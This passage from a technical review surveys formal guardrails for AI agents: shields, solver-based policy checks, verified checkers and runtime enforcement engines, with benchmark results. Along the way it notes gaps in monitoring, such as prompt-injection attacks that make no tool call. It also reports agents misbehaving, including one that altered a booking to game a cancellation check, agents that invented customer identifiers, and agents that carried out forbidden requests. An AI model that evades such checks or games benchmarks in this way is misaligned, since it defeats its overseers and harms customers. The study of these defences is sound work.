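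They also flew a drone past buildings in a wind that displaced it 5% of the time, with a horizon of 20 steps. The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between the buildings. A zero-risk shield forced a long detour and reduced the final reward. With risk limits of 3% and 5%, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. It also learned faster and got more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield. A moderate shield can evidently improve performance as well as safety, at least in a small grid world.

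A shield sometimes slows learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and a restrictive shield may prevent it from finding the best policy.

### The size of the model, and missing safe actions

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. One drone on a map of 36 cells has 36 possible positions, but ten drones have $36^{10}$ combinations of positions, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, which is far too few for many real applications.

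The usual reply is that a shield needs only the features that matter for safety. The drone's shield can ignore the package's destination and the temperature. The online shop's shield for the identity rule and the 14-day deadline would need to track whether the customer has passed the check, whether the shop has paid, and how many days are left. With 0 to 14 days left, there are $2 \times 2 \times 15 = 60$ states, however long or strange the conversation with the language model becomes. If an identity check can take three days, the shield would make the system start it while at least three days remain.

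The shop example also shows that a safe action may not exist. Suppose a customer with a valid claim never answers the identity check. The shop must then either pay an unchecked customer or miss the deadline. Since the customer can force a violation from the first day, the starting state is outside the winning region and no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible. Here the shop could pause the countdown to the deadline while it waits for the customer.

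A probabilistic shield can also run out of acceptable actions partway through a run, as the drone does in cell 4A, and then it needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. The shield used by Brorholt and colleagues allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest achievable. That is a sensible way to limit the damage, but the lowest achievable risk may still be far above the permitted level.

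## The view that written rules should be translated into logic and checked by a solver

A monitor or a shield requires formulas, but the online shop's refund rules are several pages of English. Supporters of translation propose converting the whole document into logic once. An SMT solver could then check the rules against each other and individual decisions against the rules.

Real rulebooks contain contradictions. *CLASH* (2026) reports five in a university's policies and a federal manual for civilian personnel. Its method uses language models to find them, but a solver can search every case once the rules are translated into formulas.

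### Two clauses that overpay

Suppose the shop's rulebook has these two clauses:

1. A customer who cancels an order gets back the full price.
2. A customer whose complaint the shop upholds gets 10% of the price as compensation.

Let $k$ mean that the customer cancelled and $m$ that the shop upheld a complaint. Write $p$ for the price, $a$ and $b$ for the two payments and $r$ for their total. The translation is

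$$k \Rightarrow a = p, \quad \neg k \Rightarrow a = 0, \quad m \Rightarrow b = 0.1p, \quad \neg m \Rightarrow b = 0, \quad r = a + b.$$

To check the price cap, we add $p > 0$ and the negated cap, $r > p$, and ask the solver whether all these conditions can hold together. They can, and the solver returns a case such as $k$ and $m$ both true, $p = 60$ and $r = 66$. A customer who complains about a late $60 kettle and then cancels the order gets back $66. No clause breaks the cap on its own, so testing the clauses separately would miss this violation.

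The two formulas that begin with "not" don't appear in the written clauses. Without them, the solver could also return a case in which a customer who neither cancelled nor complained gets $500 for the $60 kettle. That result would reveal a gap in the clauses, which don't specify this customer's refund. A more direct way to find gaps is to have the solver search for two different refunds that both satisfy the rules on the same facts.

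The shop might respond by adding the price cap as a third clause. For a customer who cancels and complains, the rulebook then requires a payment of $66 and forbids any payment above $60. But the solver would still report that the rulebook is satisfiable, because a customer who only cancels causes no conflict. To find the contradiction, someone has to ask the solver about customers who do both. Only the shop can decide whether compensation should count towards the cap.

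A person could check these four combinations of $k$ and $m$ by hand. With 30 yes/no conditions there would be about a billion.

### Auditing the requirements for a medical device

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, apply this kind of query to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. In their system, VERIMED, a language model translates the requirements into formulas over 85 shared variables. Most have the form "if $p_i$ holds, then $q_i$ must hold". Write $\rho_i$ for the whole formula and $C$ for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. For each such requirement, VERIMED gives the solver four queries:

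| Query | Formula | If no case satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the requirements hold together? | $C \wedge \rho_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \rho_n$ | The requirements contradict each other |
| Can the condition arise? | $C \wedge p_i$ | The requirement never applies |
| Can anything break the requirement? | $C \wedge p_i \wedge \neg q_i$ | The background facts already guarantee it |
| Do the other requirements leave it any work? | $C \wedge \bigwedge_{j \neq i} \rho_j \wedge p_i \wedge \neg q_i$ | The requirement is redundant |

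The requirements passed the first three checks, and the fourth flagged two as redundant. One of the two says that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requirement is that the pressure must always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so if the machine meets it, the alarm condition never arises.

Deleting the alarm on these grounds would be a serious mistake, since it is presumably there to protect the patient when the machine fails to keep the pressure up. The query assumes that every other requirement holds, including those that a faulty machine would break. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again at the requirement.

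Passing the consistency check is also weak evidence that the requirements are right. Hall and Eiers planted a fault in each of the 64 requirements in turn, such as a changed threshold or a reversed action, and none of the faults made the set inconsistent. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing the altered formula with the original. A company whose document was wrong from the start would have no correct original to compare it with.

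Another test looks for ambiguity by translating each requirement five times and using the solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. They were not equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, one air-detection threshold applies to flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and another to flows of 200 to 400 mL/min, and the translations differed for a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. After a language model rewrote the 12 requirements using the solver's examples, all the translations agreed. The machine's designers would still have to confirm that the new wording is what they meant.

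The solver's counterexamples were most useful for correcting answers. A language model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation, with up to five attempts at repair. With no feedback, 55.4% of its final answers followed from the formulas. This rose to 80.0% when VERIMED listed the requirements an answer broke, and to 98.5% when it also supplied a counterexample. However, the answers were marked against the same formulas, so a mistranslated requirement would make a wrong answer count as correct.

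In this pipeline, the solver's results about the formulas are exact, but language models translate the requirements, questions and answers, and those translations can be wrong. The formulas also describe only one moment at a time, so Hall and Eiers had to approximate requirements that concern a whole trace, such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

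Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a solver-based service for checking chatbots that answer questions about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service works.

**Building the policy model.** The system splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements it can formalise and translates them into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If the output contains errors such as bad syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so the system then merges variables whose names and descriptions are close in meaning. The resulting *policy model* $M$ consists of the rules and a list of variables with English descriptions.

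In an optional vetting step, people who know the policy can then correct the model $M$. An automatic check warns them of unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read the rules as formulas or as English sentences generated from fixed templates, and they can write test questions with the expected verdicts. The solver can also generate test cases and derive their verdicts from $M$, so an expert who disagrees with a verdict has found an error in $M$.

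When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models (three in the main tests) each translate the question and answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the customer has at least $50 and the conclusion that the customer can enter.

**Testing agreement.** The solver compares the $n$ translations and gives each claim a confidence score:

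$$\mathrm{conf}(P, C) = \frac{\#\{T : T \models (P \Rightarrow C) \text{ and } T \not\models \neg P\}}{n}.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies", and $T$ stands for one model's translation. The first condition counts every translation that implies the claim, even if its formulas look different. The second excludes translations that rule out the premises, because "if $P$ then $C$" is trivially true when $P$ can't hold. By default, all the translations must support the claim.

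Three models can mistranslate a sentence in the same way. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) finds that the largest group of equivalent translations is sometimes wrong, especially when the translations differ widely.

**Giving a verdict.** The system returns the first verdict in this list whose condition holds:

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
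|---|---|---|
| Too complex | Text or translation exceeds a size limit | No result |
| Translation ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | No result |
| No translations | The policy model's variables can't express the text | No result |
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | $M \wedge P \models \neg C$ | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | $M \wedge P \models C$ | The conclusion must be true |
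| Satisfiable | Neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ follows | The conclusion could be true or false |

To test for "valid", the solver looks for a case in which $M$ and $P$ hold but $C$ fails. The order of the list matters because contradictory premises imply everything. If the system didn't test for "impossible" first, a claim with impossible premises would be both valid and invalid.

### A park ticket for $35.40

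Bayless and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a park that has these rules:

- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee.
- Customers may pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits come in units of five, which cost $3.
- A customer who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
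- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

Without credits, the low-season price is $37.50. The 40% discount reduces it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75. This is 35 cents too much, so the chatbot seems to be right.

With credits, the discount is only 25%, so the fee is $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125. Credits can cover at most half of this, about $19.06, which allows up to three units:

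| Credits used | Cost of credits | Remaining cash | Total before tax | Total with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3 | $33.125 | $36.125 | $39.7375 |
| 10 | $6 | $28.125 | $34.125 | $37.5375 |
| 15 | $9 | $23.125 | $32.125 | $35.3375 |

Fifteen credits bring the total to $35.3375, about six cents under the budget. The chatbot's "no" is therefore consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The system also returns one scenario with three units of credits, in which the senior gets in, and one with none, in which the senior doesn't. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly classified the "no" as valid.

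This verdict depends on how one reads "final expense". If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the option with 15 credits would cost about $35.94 and neither way of paying would fit the budget, so the chatbot's answer would be valid.

### How often the approvals are right

Bayless and colleagues tested the service on 522 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 349 were correct and 173 should fail the check. They made most of the 173 from correct answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. No human vetted the policy models. The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, or three per answer.

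The main result was a soundness rate of 99.2%, with a recall of 15.6%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves. The soundness rate is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so it also counts decisions not to approve an answer. Of the 176 answers the service approved, 13 were wrong, so about 7% of its "valid" verdicts were mistaken, far more than a reader might expect from a soundness rate of 99.2%.

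A checker that approves nothing would have a soundness rate of 100%. A checker that approved 176 of these answers at random would wrongly approve about 58 of them and still score 96.3%.

An, Bayless and colleagues later published a revised version under the same title, with a slightly larger test set. The soundness rate rose to 99.4% and the recall fell to 14.9%, with 10 wrong approvals out of 179. The table gives both versions, with the last column calculated from the counts:

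| Version and method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| First: one translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| First: language-model judge, three of three | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| Later: three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
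| Later: one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Later: language-model judge, three of three | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Later: LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", so they also report recall. They chose the measure because a company whose chatbot has thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one request is to be wrongly approved. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but an employee about to pay a refund because the verdict was "valid" needs the figure in the last column.

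By that measure, the evidence for the more elaborate pipeline is weak. Requiring three translations to agree made the approvals slightly less reliable in the first version and slightly more reliable in the later one. A language-model judge that had to approve an answer three times out of three did almost as well and approved about twice as many correct answers. All these comparisons rest on 30 or fewer wrong approvals per method. LINC, an earlier method that also combines a language model with formal logic, made only one wrong approval but failed to produce a verdict in 696 of 1,689 cases.

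*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls the low recall a significant pitfall. Bayless and colleagues reply that wrong approvals are far worse than wrong rejections in regulated industries, and that a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 10.8% to 43.9%. The later version reports a rise from 9% to 46%.

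It is less clear how many of the newly approved answers are correct. On the public questions, ten rounds of revision raised the number of approved answers from 55 to 123 out of 522. Bayless and colleagues measured soundness against the three-out-of-three judge and got 89.9%, which implies that the judge rejected about 53 of the 123. The judge rejects most correct answers, so many of the 53 may be correct. Still, revising an answer until the checker approves it gives the checker more chances to make a mistake.

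### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The service did better after people had corrected the policy model. Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's customer service policy and tested the result on 44 correct and 18 incorrect statements, before and after several person-hours of vetting:

| Policy model | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
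| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

This result is encouraging, but the test was small and only about a third of it was held out from the vetting. With no errors in 20 approvals, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of approvals that are wrong extends to about 17%.

One fault in the unvetted model resembles the conflict between the shop's clauses. The policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model translated both as rules without exceptions, so a question about a passenger denied boarding got the verdict "impossible", together with the two conflicting rules. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses a different kind of logic, answer-set programming, in which an exception can override a general rule. The paper's translation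 can still leave out parts of a policy.

Vetting a long document takes much more work. An and colleagues ran the translator on 274 pages and got 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables.

Once $M$, $P$ and $C$ are fixed, the verdict follows logically, and a third party can check it with separate software. The translations of the policy and of each answer remain statistical. If the solver works correctly, every wrong approval in these tests must therefore come from a translation error or a labeling error in the test set.

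A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the claim may pass. AWS also warns that the solver may time out on non-linear arithmetic, such as exponents, so it could time out on a rule about compound interest.

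The service only reports its verdicts, and the customer's software has to act on them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer AWS service that itself blocks an agent's forbidden tool calls.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Another approach is to translate each rule into a small program that checks proposed actions, and to prove that the program is correct. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a policy and, for each rule, writes a formal specification, a checker, and a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof checker Lean then accepts or rejects the proof.

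For example, take the retail rule in τ²-Bench about which payment methods may receive a refund. Let $s$ be the original payment method and $t$ the proposed one. The specification is $t = s$ or $t$ is a gift card, and the theorem has the form

$$\forall s, t:\ \mathrm{check}(s,t) = \mathrm{true} \iff \big(t = s \ \vee\ \mathrm{GiftCard}(t)\big).$$

The left-to-right implication means the checker never approves a forbidden payment method, and the converse means it never rejects a permitted one. A person still has to compare the specification with the English sentence, but no longer has to read the checker's code. Bhat and colleagues compared all 20 rules in the benchmark's telecom policy with their specifications and found no mismatches. Generating the telecom checkers cost about $2.

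At run time, the checkers examine an agent's proposed actions and return an explanation when one breaks a rule. The agent can then try again, up to a limit of five corrections. The table shows how this affected a language model, Qwen3-30B, on 114 telecom tasks:

| Checkers | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules found by examining 10 training tasks | 71.1% |
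| Plus a check that the agent has done everything the user asked | 87.7% |
| All of these, with Lean proofs for the policy checkers | 83.8% |

The written policy accounts for about 10 of the 55 percentage points gained. Much of the rest came from requirements that the policy omits or gets wrong. For instance, the policy allows an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark expects exactly 2 GB. A proof that a checker follows the written rule can't reveal this kind of mismatch.

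The proofs also didn't raise the success rate. The version without them used Python checkers that people had validated by hand, so the comparison suggests that proofs can replace most of that manual validation while lowering performance slightly.

Task success only indirectly measures whether an agent follows the rules. Bhat and colleagues measured compliance directly for two rules they could check from the logs, and it rose from 62% to 100%. On a safety benchmark with vague rules, such as not ignoring "potential risks", checkers based on the policy and the user's request raised the safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%, but helpfulness on tasks the agent could safely complete fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

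The theorem covers every pair of values $s$ and $t$, but it doesn't prove that the checker receives the right values. The system reads a tool call's name and arguments directly from the call's fields, and it made no errors in 14,587 calls. A small language model extracts other values, such as a phone number or travel status, from the user's messages. It made no errors in 398 extractions, which is good statistical evidence for these tasks but not a proof.

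If the extractor doesn't find a value, the checker returns "unknown" and the agent carries on as if there were no checker. A shop with a hard constraint on its refund tool would need to change this so that "unknown" blocks the payment.

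## Enforcing formal rules on language-model agents

A language model that handles refunds may write in its reasoning that it has verified the customer when it has not. A program can't verify this claim from the text, because free text has no formal semantics. But to pay a refund, the model has to issue a tool call such as `refund(order="K17", amount=60, method="card A")`, and a program can read the tool's name, its arguments and its place in the sequence of calls. A rule engine can therefore ignore what the model wrote and look for a successful identity check in the trace. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, whether because it has misunderstood the task or because it has followed hostile instructions in a document.

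Rules on tool calls don't cover what the model tells people. If it promises a customer $500 without making a tool call, the engine has nothing to check. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and checked the tool calls against formal rules. Of the attacks that the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others changed its written answer.

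### One refund request, from proposal to verdict

Suppose the shop enforces the identity rule and the price cap, and also requires refunds to go to the card used for the purchase. A customer who bought a $60 kettle with card A (order K17) asks for a $66 refund to card B, and the model proposes that refund.

The engine holds the call before it reaches the payment system and checks that each argument has the right type. It reads the price, the original card and the order's owner from the shop's database, because any of these may be wrong in the conversation. It then adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and evaluates the rules on the result.

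| Proposed call | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $66 to card B | Blocked: no identity check | The model asks for the customer's email address |
| Look up the customer by email | Allowed | The tool returns the customer who placed order K17 |
| Refund $66 to card B | Blocked: above the price, and the wrong card | The model receives both reasons |
| Refund $60 to card A | Allowed | The shop pays, and the trace records the result |

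The engine leaves blocked calls out of the trace so that a rule such as "at most one refund per order" doesn't count refunds that never happened.

If the customer insists on card B, no permitted refund will satisfy them, and the model has to decline or hand over to a person. The rule can specify the response. In Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, a rule blocks the call by default, but it can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human.

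Consent is harder to check than a price because it exists only in the conversation. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gives the agent an extra tool that only records that the customer agreed. Agent-C can then guarantee that a record of consent comes before the refund, but not that the customer consented.

### Rules about calls and their order

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For the price cap, the trigger is a call to the refund tool, the condition is that the amount exceeds the price, and the response is to stop the call. Such rules are easy to read and quick to check. The developers of Agent-C, a rival system, say that AgentSpec provides no formal guarantee of enforcement and can't express conditions on the data that the tools hold.

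Agent-C's own language has constructs such as *Before*, *After* and *Seq* (one call followed by another), and its rules can refer to earlier outputs and to the shop's database. The identity rule becomes

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{refund}_t \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \mathrm{check}_{t'} \wedge \mathrm{output}_{t'} = \mathrm{owner}(\mathrm{order}_t).$$

The last condition prevents a customer from passing the identity check and then asking for a refund on someone else's order.

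When the model proposes a call, Agent-C gives an SMT solver the trace, the call and the rules. It accepts the call only if the solver finds that some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. This check is weaker than a shield's lookahead, because the continuation only has to be logically possible. For example, a rule that a receipt must follow every refund remains satisfiable even if the receipt system is down.

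Agent-C enforces rules while the model is generating its answer. With an open-weight model, it can replace a single argument of the wrong type, or go back to the tool's name if the whole call breaks a rule. Providers of closed models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to resend the entire prompt. In retail tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, backtracking led to 42.1% task success and used 359 output tokens per step, compared with 36.5% and 600 tokens for resending the prompt.

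The paper proves that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally complies with the rules. A run can end in an error state with an obligation still unmet, such as sending a receipt. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

### Rules about where information came from

Some rules depend on what influenced a call. The shop may want to block a refund if the instructions for it came from an email attachment, even if the model read the attachment many steps earlier. FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, in which `:-` means "if":

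```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a).
```

The second line applies to its own results, so the label spreads along a chain of any length. Evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts. A denial overrides any permission.

Like the monitors described earlier, FORGE must observe every relevant action, and the facts it records must be accurate. If both conditions hold, an action that the rules deny never executes.

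The graph records possible influence, so everything in the model's context counts as an influence on its next message. Strict rules can therefore block a lot of harmless work. On AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent with only the benchmark's own defence completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict information-flow policy reduced attack success to 0.6%, but also reduced task completion to 33.2%. A policy based on individual arguments and on whether the user had asked for the action allowed 0.9% of attacks and 62.5% of tasks, which was still 21 percentage points fewer tasks than with the benchmark's defence alone.

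Results were better in customer service. Palumbo and colleagues ran three frontier models on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-Bench. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The engine blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success on those 33 rose by 31 points, which accounts for the entire airline gain. In these tests, a refusal with an explanation often helped the agent complete the task correctly. The engine typically decided in under a millisecond, and enforcement added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to cost.

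### Later obligations and whole plans

A rule can also require something to happen after a call. ContrAgent expresses rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, if the policy service supplies a valid refund limit, the agent stays within it. Both parts are formulas in a temporal logic for finite traces, and ContrAgent compiles them into monitors of the kind described earlier. Because the parts are separate, the shop can tell whether the agent or a faulty service caused a violation.

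If a contract requires a confirmation as the next action after a refund, ContrAgent can reject every other action until the agent sends it. If the contract requires the confirmation only eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety guarantees whose assumptions hold, live checking detects a violation exactly when a replay of the recorded trace does.

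Their tests on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven service domains, also show how much each method reduces the completion of permitted tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted tasks without the rules, 64% with the rules in its prompt, and 24% with a second language model judging each call. With ContrAgent it completed 90%, and ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task of about two seconds. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the model with the rules in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the completion rate with ContrAgent never fell below 77%.

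An agent can obey every rule so far and still have no good way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) therefore has a language model write a plan, which is verified before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program whose steps are tool calls, with conditions that decide which step comes next.

In one of their examples, a passenger wants to cancel a booking. The plan looks up the booking, works out how long ago the passenger made it, cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less, and otherwise refuses. But the airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown:

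$$\forall c \in \mathrm{Cancel}:\ \exists d \in \mathrm{FlownCheck}:\ d \prec c\ \wedge\ d.\mathrm{booking} = c.\mathrm{booking}\ \wedge\ d.\mathrm{result} = \mathrm{true}.$$

Here $d \prec c$ means that $d$ comes before $c$, and a true result means that no flight has been flown. Dafny, an automated program verifier, follows every path through the plan, finds one that cancels without the check, and rejects the plan. The model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.

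Dafny also proves that each call meets its tool's preconditions and that the plan can't get stuck. If $\Sigma(s)$ describes everything that can be true at step $s$, and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the conditions on the branches leading out of it, the proof has to show

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n.$$

In the example, the branches are "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", so one of them always applies.

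These proofs assume that the tool descriptions are correct. They also cover only the plan, and the agent can depart from it except in a strict mode that allows only the planned calls. Soteria therefore checks every call at run time too. If no plan passes after eight attempts, the agent uses the best partly verified one.

The run-time monitor improved results more than verifying the plan did. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan succeeded in 44% and committed no violations in 74%. Verification raised these figures to 46% and 80%, and a library of reusable sub-plans raised success to 50%. Adding the monitor then raised success to 60% and eliminated violations. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification left success at 32%, and the monitor raised it from 38% to 62%.

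### What the success figures count

The table gives results without and with each system. For AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria, success requires the agent to complete the task and comply fully. For ContrAgent, compliance is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent didn't carry out, and success is the share of permitted tasks that it completed.

| System | Model | Tasks | Compliance | Success | Overhead |
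|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Qwen3-32B | τ-bench retail | 37.7% → 84.1% | 25.5% → 37.4% | 23% more time |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-32B | τ-bench retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 44% more time |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | – |
| FORGE | three frontier models | τ²-Bench retail | – | 86.3% → 87.4% | 2% more cost |
| ContrAgent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | SOPBench | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% | 7% more time |
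| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 73% more cost |

The 100% figures are less informative than they look. Soteria measures compliance with the same formulas that it enforces, so the result mostly confirms that the monitor works. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones. Agent-C's theorem implies full compliance with its formulas, so a lower figure would have indicated a bug or a broken assumption. The AgentSpec row comes from Agent-C's developers, who wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. A deterministic check should catch every violation of a rule that it expresses correctly, so the 84.1% probably reflects what those rules left out.

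Agent-C's gain in success also comes partly from how success is counted, since a run that breaks a rule does not count as a success. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B complied with the rules in 37.7% of retail tasks and succeeded in 25.5%, or about two thirds of its compliant runs. With Agent-C, it complied in every task and succeeded in 53.3%. The unguarded agent may also have completed some of the newly successful tasks, but with a violation.

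The hostile tests are clearer evidence for Agent-C. In 17 retail tasks where a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the full harmful request 29% of the time when unguarded and never with Agent-C.

He and colleagues avoid the counting problem by reporting completed tasks and compliant completions separately. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks, and 46.5% without a violation, so its 90.4% with Soteria is a real improvement within their setup. But Palumbo and colleagues measured 88.4% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark without enforcement. He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, and their unguarded agent often passed customers to a human when it should have acted. Soteria's plans may therefore have mostly compensated for a weak baseline.

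The single-run results are also noisy. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria scored 60% in the main test and AgentSpec 50%. Over five runs, in which Soteria had three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning is expensive because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

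The τ²-Bench scoring can miss errors. *Veritas* (2026) tested it on 146 airline and banking tasks with correct runs, slightly wrong runs and runs that did nothing. The scoring classified every run correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one slightly wrong run. On some tasks, it gave the same score to a correct run and a run that did nothing, so an engine that blocked every action would get credit on them.

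### The verifier tax

Sceptics object that blocking bad steps doesn't make the whole task safe, because the agent may give up or reach the same result by another route. One paper describes an unguarded agent that altered a booking to meet the conditions for cancellation, then cancelled it and received full marks on the benchmark. The paper's own cancellation formula checks the booking's recorded status, so on its own it would accept the altered booking once the agent had looked it up again.

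*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence for the objection. The researchers ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They report that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

Each model ran in three arrangements: alone, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a planner and a verifier that had the policy rules in its prompt. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions. After a refusal, the agent could revise its proposal, but if the verifier refused three times in a row, the last proposal went through. With three runs of each task, there were 2,970 conversations in total.

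| Model and tasks | Alone: all successes | Alone: safe successes | With policy verifier: all successes | With policy verifier: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or slightly higher. The main drawback was extra computation, since setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

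Refusals alone barely reduced overall success. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of conversations with neither a refusal nor a tool error, 18.7% of those with only refusals, and 7.7% of those with both. The rule that let a third refused proposal through applied in only 28 conversations, one of which succeeded.

The low safe success rate came mostly from agents inventing customer identifiers and using them to look up accounts, instead of waiting for customers to give their details. The study's auditing script counts this as a violation and found it in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. But the verifier's prompt instructed it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, which meant allowing the most common violation. The 94% interception figure probably excludes most of these cases.

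### Why Agent-C reported the opposite

In both Sah and colleagues' verifier-tax study and the Agent-C tests, a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the rules. Yet the success rate with Agent-C was between 35% and 80%, depending on the model and the tasks. Enforcement can't explain most of the gap between the two studies, because even without it, agents scored between 11% and 77% in the Agent-C tests but only between 0% and 2.6% in the verifier-tax study.

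Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define a violation. Agent-C's identity rule requires a successful lookup that returns the owner of the order. If the agent guessed the owner's email address correctly, the lookup would satisfy the rule. Agent-C's trace contains tool calls and their results but not the customer's messages, so Agent-C can't check who supplied the address. The auditor in the other study would call the same conversation unsafe.

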